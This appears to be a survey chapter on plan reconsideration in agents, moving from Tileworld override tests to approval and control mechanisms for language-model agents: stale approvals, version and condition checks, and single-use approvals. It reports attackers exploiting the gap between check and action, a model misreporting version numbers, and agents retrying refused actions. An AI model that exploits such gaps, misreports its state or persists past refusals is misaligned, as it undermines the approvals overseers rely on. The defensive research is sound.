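Cariani thinks the existing tests either are too closely tied to Tileworld or take too much computation. The points test fails as soon as the goal changes. Suppose an agent has 97 points, wants to reach 100 as early as possible, and is heading for a distant 6-point hole. If a 4-point hole opens next to the agent, filling it would get the agent to 100 sooner, but the points test rejects that hole because it is worth less.

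Kinny and Georgeff's schedules are based on elapsed time, although changes in the agent's surroundings or goals are what matter. This criticism is fair if the agent can easily observe those changes. A silent train has a time limit because it can't easily observe them.

A more general test would compare how desirable the two options are overall. But deliberation consists mostly of working that out, so the test would save very little work. It would also need a threshold for the difference, which would be meaningless without a defined scale of desirability.

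Cariani also criticizes the adaptive rule, which Schut and colleagues used again in a later paper. He doubts that its two quantities are good estimates of value, since they leave out how many points the holes are worth and whether the new holes are close. The average distance is also larger near the edge of the grid, so an agent there tends to keep its plan just because of its position. His deeper objection is that the agent only compares two features of its surroundings, and that calling this "reasoning about reasoning" explains nothing.

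His own test uses such features openly. The desirability of an option depends on several factors, such as a hole's points and its distance, and the agent knows some of them at almost no cost. Cariani calls these *known determinants*. The override opens if, for at least one of them,

dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current choice) > τᵢ

where dᵢ scores an option on factor i and τᵢ is the threshold for that factor. If the current hole is worth 3 points, a new one is worth 7, and the threshold for points is 3, the agent deliberates. It might then keep its plan because the new hole is too far away. If the agent can read a hole's points only from close by, it ignores the points of distant holes and doesn't walk over to check.

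The test compares the new option only with the current answer to the same question, in this case which hole to fill next. If the plan doesn't yet answer that question, the option stays blocked until ordinary planning gets to it. Deliberation itself needn't use the separate scores. An agent could keep a rough model of its own preferences and use it only for the override.

Cariani hasn't tested the proposal in a simulation and says that somebody should. One likely difficulty is that a large improvement on any single factor is enough to make the agent reconsider, so adding factors can make it reconsider more often but never less often. The designer would have to raise the thresholds to compensate, and Cariani gives no method for setting them.

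### Deliberation that always produces a plan

In all these experiments, an agent that deliberated could form a new plan if there was anything to do. Schut and Wooldridge's agent could see the whole grid, its moves always worked, and it went to the nearest hole. It didn't have several models that might rank the holes differently. The experiments therefore measure how much an agent loses by spending time on deliberation, but not how much it would lose if its models disagreed. Bratman and colleagues have the agent give up a plan that it believes it can no longer carry out, which will often start new deliberation. They don't discuss what the agent should do if that deliberation ends without a choice.

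An agent whose replanning is blocked spends time deliberating and gets no new plan. If the cautious agent in the table above needed four steps for each attempt and no attempt passed its approval test, it would still take 50 steps to reach the hole, on the same route that the bold agent covers in 14. This suggests that a blocked agent shouldn't try again at every step when planning is slow. The hospital robot gains nothing from comparing its routes again until it learns something that could change one of the models' rankings, such as a porter coming through the door.

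An agent that used both Cariani's test and the unanimity rule could often start deliberating but seldom reach a new decision. The test reopens the question when an option is much better in one respect, which may not be enough to satisfy the rule.

Tileworld also has no dangerous plans. An agent that follows an old plan for too long walks to a hole that has disappeared, and one that stops to plan loses a few points. By contrast, the cart in the control example keeps rolling towards the wall while its controller computes.

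## Language-model agents: approvals that are out of date when used

A *language-model agent* uses a language model to choose and call software tools. It can do more harm with an outdated plan than a Tileworld agent can, because its tools may pay invoices, delete files or change who can read a database. Companies therefore often require approval before such an agent does anything important. The approval may come from a person, a fixed rule or a second language model, and some time always passes before the agent acts on it.

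*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles insurance claims. The agent may approve payouts below 5,000 dollars without a senior reviewer, and it approves one of 4,800 dollars. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to 7,200 dollars. The approval was correct when the agent gave it, but the payout now needs a senior reviewer, so the plan to pay is no longer valid. A payment system that checks only whether an approval is on file will still make the payment.

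### The gap between approval and use

Security researchers call this the *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem, in which a program checks a condition and later acts as if it still held. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work that each took at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an earlier call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call relied on its staying the same. An attacker can exploit this by changing what was read between the two calls, but ordinary changes can cause the same failure.

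Designers can shorten the gap by merging pairs of tool calls into single operations, so that the model does no reasoning between them. When Lilienthal and Hong did this, the average gap fell from 1.7 seconds to less than 0.1. Merging calls doesn't help when the gap contains a person's decision, which may take hours.

Systems that wait for a person differ in what they do with the answer. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the tool call while the person decides, then resumes where it stopped. The agent can't alter the call after the person has approved it, but the world may have changed in the meantime. The system in *Faramesh* (2026) evaluates the action again with the person's approval as an added input, so the approval alone doesn't authorise the action. *Right to History* (2026) describes a system that sends an approved action back through its checks, because the agent's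 authority may have changed during the wait. That system also treats a missed deadline as a refusal.

Bhadane and colleagues explicitly make the same separation between an *approval*, which is a recorded decision, and an *allowance*, which is permission to act on it now. The allowance lapses when anything the decision relied on changes. If the insurance estimate rose to 7,200 dollars and then fell back to 4,800, the old allowance would not return, and the agent would need a new decision. In 42 scripted cases, their controller identified 15 approvals that had become invalid. It held back 14 of the actions and took steps to compensate for the one that had already gone through. The comparison system did not recheck approvals at all, so the result shows only that the controller follows its own rules.

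### Testing an approval by its age

The simplest way to decide whether an old approval still counts is by its age. A train that loses radio contact brakes after a fixed time, whatever has happened on the line. Shraga and colleagues instead estimate a separate validity period for each approval:

validity period in steps = distance to the safety limit ÷ average recent change per step

One of the five simulators, DeltaIoT, models a network of wireless devices in which an action is acceptable only while packet loss, the share of messages that go missing, is at most 0.10. Suppose packet loss is 0.07 and has recently changed by about 0.01 per step. It is 0.03 below the limit, so an approval lasts three steps. If the approver takes two seconds to answer and the controller acts every quarter of a second, the approval is eight steps old when it arrives, and the system rejects it. If packet loss had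 been changing by only 0.003 per step, the approval would have lasted ten steps, and the system would have accepted it.

An approval's age runs from the measurement the approver relied on, so a slow approver uses up part of the validity period, much as a delayed message does under the German limit on radio silence.

The average gives the latest change a weight of 10%, so it reacts slowly. Suppose the average is 0.01 and packet loss jumps from 0.02 to 0.07. The new average is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.014, which gives a validity period of two steps. But another jump of the same size would take packet loss to 0.12, past the limit, after one step. Shraga and colleagues accept that a sudden change can outpace the estimate, which they describe as a rule of thumb rather than a guarantee.

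They tested it with approvals that were eight steps old. The table shows the share of correct approvals that had become wrong by the time the agent used them.

| Simulator | No age test | With the validity period |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT (wireless devices) | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| SimTune (cloud computing) | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| mRUBiS (self-repairing software) | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Switch (object detection) | 6.8% | 0.0% |
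| Simdex (job scheduling) | 3.4% | 0.6% |

A test can lower these figures simply by refusing almost everything. Shraga and colleagues examined how refusals affected reward only in DeltaIoT. The average reward there was −960 with the validity period, the same as without any age test, and −1,200 with a fixed deadline. Every approval in that experiment was eight steps old, so a fixed deadline could only accept or refuse them all, and it presumably refused them all. The validity period could treat them differently because some systems were further from the limit or changing more slowly.

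In two of the simulators, DeltaIoT and SimTune, a verdict's age alone was a poor guide to whether it still held. The correct verdict on a proposed action had changed in nearly half of all cases after one step, and in about the same share after eight. These figures overstate the danger because they include refusals that should have become approvals, but they suggest that no practical deadline would have been short enough.

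The approvals in the main experiment came from an exact rule, not from a language model. In a separate test on DeltaIoT, four small language models acted as approvers, and between 11.5% and 36.8% of their approvals were wrong eight steps later. Some of these approvals had been wrong from the start, and no age limit can correct that kind of error. Shraga and colleagues have not yet tested the validity period on a language model's approvals.

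The formula also works only for a quantity that changes gradually. The insurance estimate stays at 4,800 dollars until it jumps to 7,200. Before the jump, its recent change is zero, so the formula would give the approval the longest validity period the designer allows.

When an approval is too old, the system switches to a fallback the designer chose. The tested version is labelled "last_safe", which suggests that it returned to an earlier safe setting, and that would be a form of carrying on. Shraga and colleagues warn that doing nothing or holding an action back is not inherently safe either.

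### Testing whether the plan's inputs have changed

An agent can compare the facts behind its plan with the current facts instead of measuring time. This is harder when one agent makes the plan and another carries it out. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) gives the example of two agents that share a memory. The first reads version 3 of a customer's requirement and stores a plan to ship the order. The customer then cancels, which creates version 4. The second agent fetches the latest plan and the latest requirement, then follows the plan and ships the order, even though the plan was based on version 3.

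Their system, PlanFence, stores each plan with links to the exact versions of the inputs used to make it. The application's code records these links, so the language model doesn't have to list the inputs it used. Before an important action, PlanFence compares three versions of each input: the one used to make the plan, the one the acting agent holds, and the one the input's owner has now.

| Situation | Behind the plan | Held by the agent | Held by the owner | Response |
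|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 3 | 3 | 3 | Act |
| The customer cancelled, and the agent knows | 3 | 4 | 4 | Replan |
| The plan is current, but the agent's copy is old | 4 | 3 | 4 | Fetch version 4 and replan |
| The links are missing | unknown | 4 | 4 | Block |

A check on the agent's memory alone would compare only the last two versions and would miss the second case.

Chen and colleagues first ran 30 workflows without a check. In 28, the plan was based on the original requirement. In 15 of those, the acting agent had the revised requirement and still took the wrong action. They then tested an existing checker, S-Bus, which records what an agent reads during a session and looks for later changes. S-Bus detected all 30 conflicts when the same session had made the plan, but none when the plan came from another agent, because the acting agent had read only the new requirement.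 It again detected all 30 once the researchers supplied the versions on which the inherited plan was based.

The improvement from 0 to 30 therefore came from keeping the plan's history, not from a better checker. PlanFence recovers the same history from its links. It detected 29 of 30 conflicts in this test, and the remaining trial timed out during start-up.

In another 30 workflows, five live agents worked together, and the researchers revised the requirement after the planning stage. Agents that only refreshed their memory acted on the old plan every time, but this was very likely because they refreshed it after choosing the action. With PlanFence, all 30 workflows ended correctly. When the acting agent instead refreshed its memory before choosing, it chose correctly in 28 of 30 cases, but none of the workflows succeeded because another agent later checked the work against old information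 and undid it.

### One new plan, then a block

PlanFence allows the agent to replan once. If the inputs have changed again by the time the new plan is ready, it blocks the action. The agent can therefore recover from a single change, but not when the inputs keep changing. Chen and colleagues simulated a replanning delay of two seconds while the relevant inputs changed twice a second, so about four changes arrived during each attempt. PlanFence blocked the action in all 30 trials. When the same number of changes affected only unrelated information, all 30 trials succeeded.

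This is a form of blocked replanning in which the models don't disagree. The agent can make a new plan, but the plan is always out of date before it can pass the test. More attempts would not help much if each one took as long as the first. The agent would need to plan faster, or the inputs would have to stay the same for a few seconds.

Checking just before the action also takes time. In a simulation of mobile-network delays, PlanFence added between 143 and 237 milliseconds per action, however often the inputs changed. Announcing every change to every agent instead added 52 milliseconds when changes were rare and 1,196 when they were frequent. Announcements added less delay than PlanFence when there was about one change or fewer per action.

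PlanFence doesn't detect changes in inputs that the application didn't declare. It also doesn't check whether the plan was good. In a control test without changes, two of 30 recorded decisions passed the check but were wrong. An input can also change after the owner replies and before the action takes effect. This happened once in the live tests, although the gap is much shorter than before.

### Testing whether the safety conditions still hold

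A check for changed inputs flags stale plans even when they are still valid. If the hospital robot used this check, it would cancel its plan because of a trolley, even if the trolley left it enough room. An agent can avoid such false alarms by rechecking the conditions for the action, much as an automated car can check a stored trajectory against the obstacles it now detects.

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a refund of 80 pounds. The agent's refund limit is 100 pounds, the item has a defect, and nobody has paid the refund yet. The agent proposes the payment and waits for approval. The table shows five changes that could happen during the wait. The last column gives the response of the paper's system to each change. The other two response columns show how the earlier tests would respond if the approval were still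 within its age limit and the application had declared every input.

| Change during the wait | Age | Changed inputs | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Pay | Replan | Pay, using the new name |
| The limit falls to 90 | Pay | Replan | Pay |
| A correction shows no defect | Pay | Replan | Replan |
| The limit falls to 50 | Pay | Replan | Block |
| Another worker pays the refund | Pay again | Replan | Block |

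The age test allows three wrong payments, while the input test allows none but discards two good plans. Replacing those plans may take more than a few seconds of computing, because a new plan may need a new approval, and the facts can change again during that wait.

When an input changes, Lyu and colleagues' system checks the affected conditions rather than immediately dropping the plan. It gave the intended response in all 210,000 test runs, but these repeated only 15 cases, and the researchers had written the conditions and the correct answers from the same rules. A more informative test removed some of the links between facts and conditions. When 10% of the essential links were missing, the system allowed about 10% of the unsafe actions.

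### Version checks against condition checks

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared the two approaches on a working database, using 16 operations such as restarting a job, deleting a file or giving somebody access. In one, an agent is about to promote a *snapshot*, a saved copy of data, that has passed validation and is at version 17. An audit update would move the record to version 18, but the snapshot would still be safe to promote. The record would also move to version 18 if the snapshot failed validation. A version check blocks the promotion in both cases, while a condition check rereads the validation result and blocks it only if validation has failed.

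Of 1,600 harmless changes, the version check blocked 80% and the condition check blocked none. Neither check let through an unsafe action that the declared conditions covered. With harmful changes included, 74% of attempts were completed safely under the condition check and 38% under the version check.

The 80% figure depends on the mix of cases the researchers chose. The version check blocked every harmless change to the record itself and ignored the other harmless changes, which affected only monitoring data. In a real system, the share would depend on how often people edit records in ways that don't matter.

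Zheng and colleagues then tried five dangers that the declared conditions didn't cover, with 20 trials of each:

| Change after the agent read the record | Condition check | Version check |
|---|---|---|
| The approval for a role expires | Lets the action through | Blocks |
| Somebody promotes a newer snapshot | Lets the action through | Blocks |
| Somebody else starts replacing the same password or key | Lets the action through | Blocks |
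| A new job starts using the file that the agent will delete | Lets the action through | Lets the action through |
| The quota for extra workers runs out | Lets the action through | Lets the action through |

The condition check missed all five problems because it tests only for those that somebody anticipated. The version check doesn't depend on anticipating problems, and it stopped three of them. It missed the other two because the changes were in a different database table and left the record's version the same.

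Blocking whenever either check fails would stop the same three dangers but bring back all the false alarms. A system could instead ask a person to review any changed record whose declared conditions still hold. In this experiment, the person would have seen 1,280 harmless changes and 60 dangerous ones. That much review might be acceptable for deleting customer data but hardly for restarting a job.

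The surrounding software also has to record the version number, because a language model may report it wrongly. Zheng and colleagues tried a version check that used the number the model wrote in its request, and it let through unsafe actions in 4.9% of decisions. In 44% of its proposals, one model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version, so the check passed. When the software recorded the version instead, the check let through no unsafe actions on the same proposals.

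### When the condition changes during the check

Adding the missing condition is not always enough. Zheng and colleagues tried to repair the file-deletion case by making the system check for jobs that use the file. This worked if a job had already registered its use of the file. But if the job was still registering when the deletion began, the check could read the database as it stood before the registration. The system deleted the file in all 100 such trials. The repair worked only when both operations had to take the same lock, so that the deletion waited for the registration to finish before checking.

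Lyu and colleagues found the same weakness when a condition depends on another system. They checked a refund, changed the refund policy, and then sent the payment. The database confirmed that the order itself hadn't changed and accepted all 100 payments, although the new policy forbade them. When the database also had to confirm the policy version, it rejected all 100. They deliberately changed the policy between the check and the payment, so these figures don't measure how often that would happen in practice.

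To check conditions, somebody also has to know what the approver cared about. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) test a payment whose fee rises from 20 to 21 after approval. The new fee is still within the permitted limit, so checking only the limit would let the payment through, but their system requires a new approval. This is sensible if the approver agreed to that exact payment. For the refund limit that fell from 100 to 90, requiring a new approval would be an unnecessary interruption, because the original approval did not depend on the limit being exactly 100.

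### Approvals that work only once

Ma and colleagues built ARGUS for agents whose original plan has failed. Suppose an agent must scan a report for sensitive information and have authorisation before uploading it, but the scanning service stops working. The agent proposes to use another scanner and then upload the report. ARGUS tries the plan on copies of the files. If every step meets the security requirements, it issues an identifier that the agent can use once.

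When the agent submits the identifier, ARGUS marks it as used before doing anything else. It then compares the current files and permissions with those it recorded during the trial. If somebody has edited the report, ARGUS rejects the plan, and the agent has to submit it for validation again. If nothing has changed, ARGUS repeats the trial and then checks the requirements again before each real step. The identifier stays used even if one of these checks fails, so the agent can't use it to retry a rejected plan later.

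The checks before each step matter because authorisation can end after the plan has been approved. Ma and colleagues scripted 112 cases in which the authorisation had, for example, expired or changed in scope. A version of ARGUS that treated the authorisation as fixed rejected none of the final actions. A version that rechecked it each time rejected all 112, while still allowing plans whose authorisation was valid.

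*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that issues single-use approvals to prevent duplicate payments. Each approval is tied to the current state of the task, a version of the plan, an expiry time and one execution. If the system blocks a vendor after someone has approved the vendor's invoice, the approval no longer works. The agent must claim the approval before its first step that has an effect. If it crashes after that, the approval stays used, even if no money has left the account.

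This may delay a legitimate payment, but it prevents a duplicate one, which would be worse. If the bank's reply got lost and the approval were still available, the agent could send the payment again. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the workflow stops until somebody finds out what happened.

An agent with single-use approvals has no old plan to fall back on, unlike a predictive controller or an automated car. Under ARGUS, a rejected plan has no further authority, so the agent must get a new plan or stop. This suits tasks where a delay does little harm but repeating an action could do a lot.

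### What agents do after a refusal

A language model may keep trying after an action is refused. Zheng and colleagues blocked 1,839 actions after a change had made them unsafe, and varied what they told the agent. They used small models, with at most about eight billion parameters.

| What the agent learned | Share that tried the same action again |
|---|---|
| The version has changed, with data from a possibly outdated copy | 48.2% |
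| The version has changed, with current data | 26.6% |
| A condition has failed, with current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition has failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

Current data and a clear statement that a condition had failed accounted for most of the reduction in pointless attempts. Naming the condition reduced them further, but by less than the five percentage points that the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful difference. The check stayed in place throughout, so a better message did not make the agent any safer.

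Refusals also stop useful work if the agent can't find another way. Ma and colleagues ran 864 tasks with and without enforcement. Agents acted without a required protection in 97 cases, all in runs without enforcement. But when the protective services failed and the system only blocked unsafe actions, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks. When the system also explained which requirements were missing and how to meet them, it completed 21 of 33. The agents executed only 21 single-use plans in the experiment, so most of the benefit probably came from the explanations.

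Stopping a single payment usually leaves things as they were. A plan with several steps is harder, because the check may fail halfway. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's orders to a new database. It has switched off the old one, but its permission expires before it can switch on the new one. ARGUS would stop the remaining steps and report what the agent had already done, but the shop would stay offline until somebody renewed the permission.

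Bhadane and colleagues have engineers label each action in advance as reversible, compensable or irreversible, and they require stronger checks for the last kind. This wouldn't protect the shop, because switching off the old database is reversible and only becomes harmful if the agent stops there. A designer could avoid the problem by having the agent start and test the new database before switching off the old one. The shop could then keep taking orders wherever the agent stopped.
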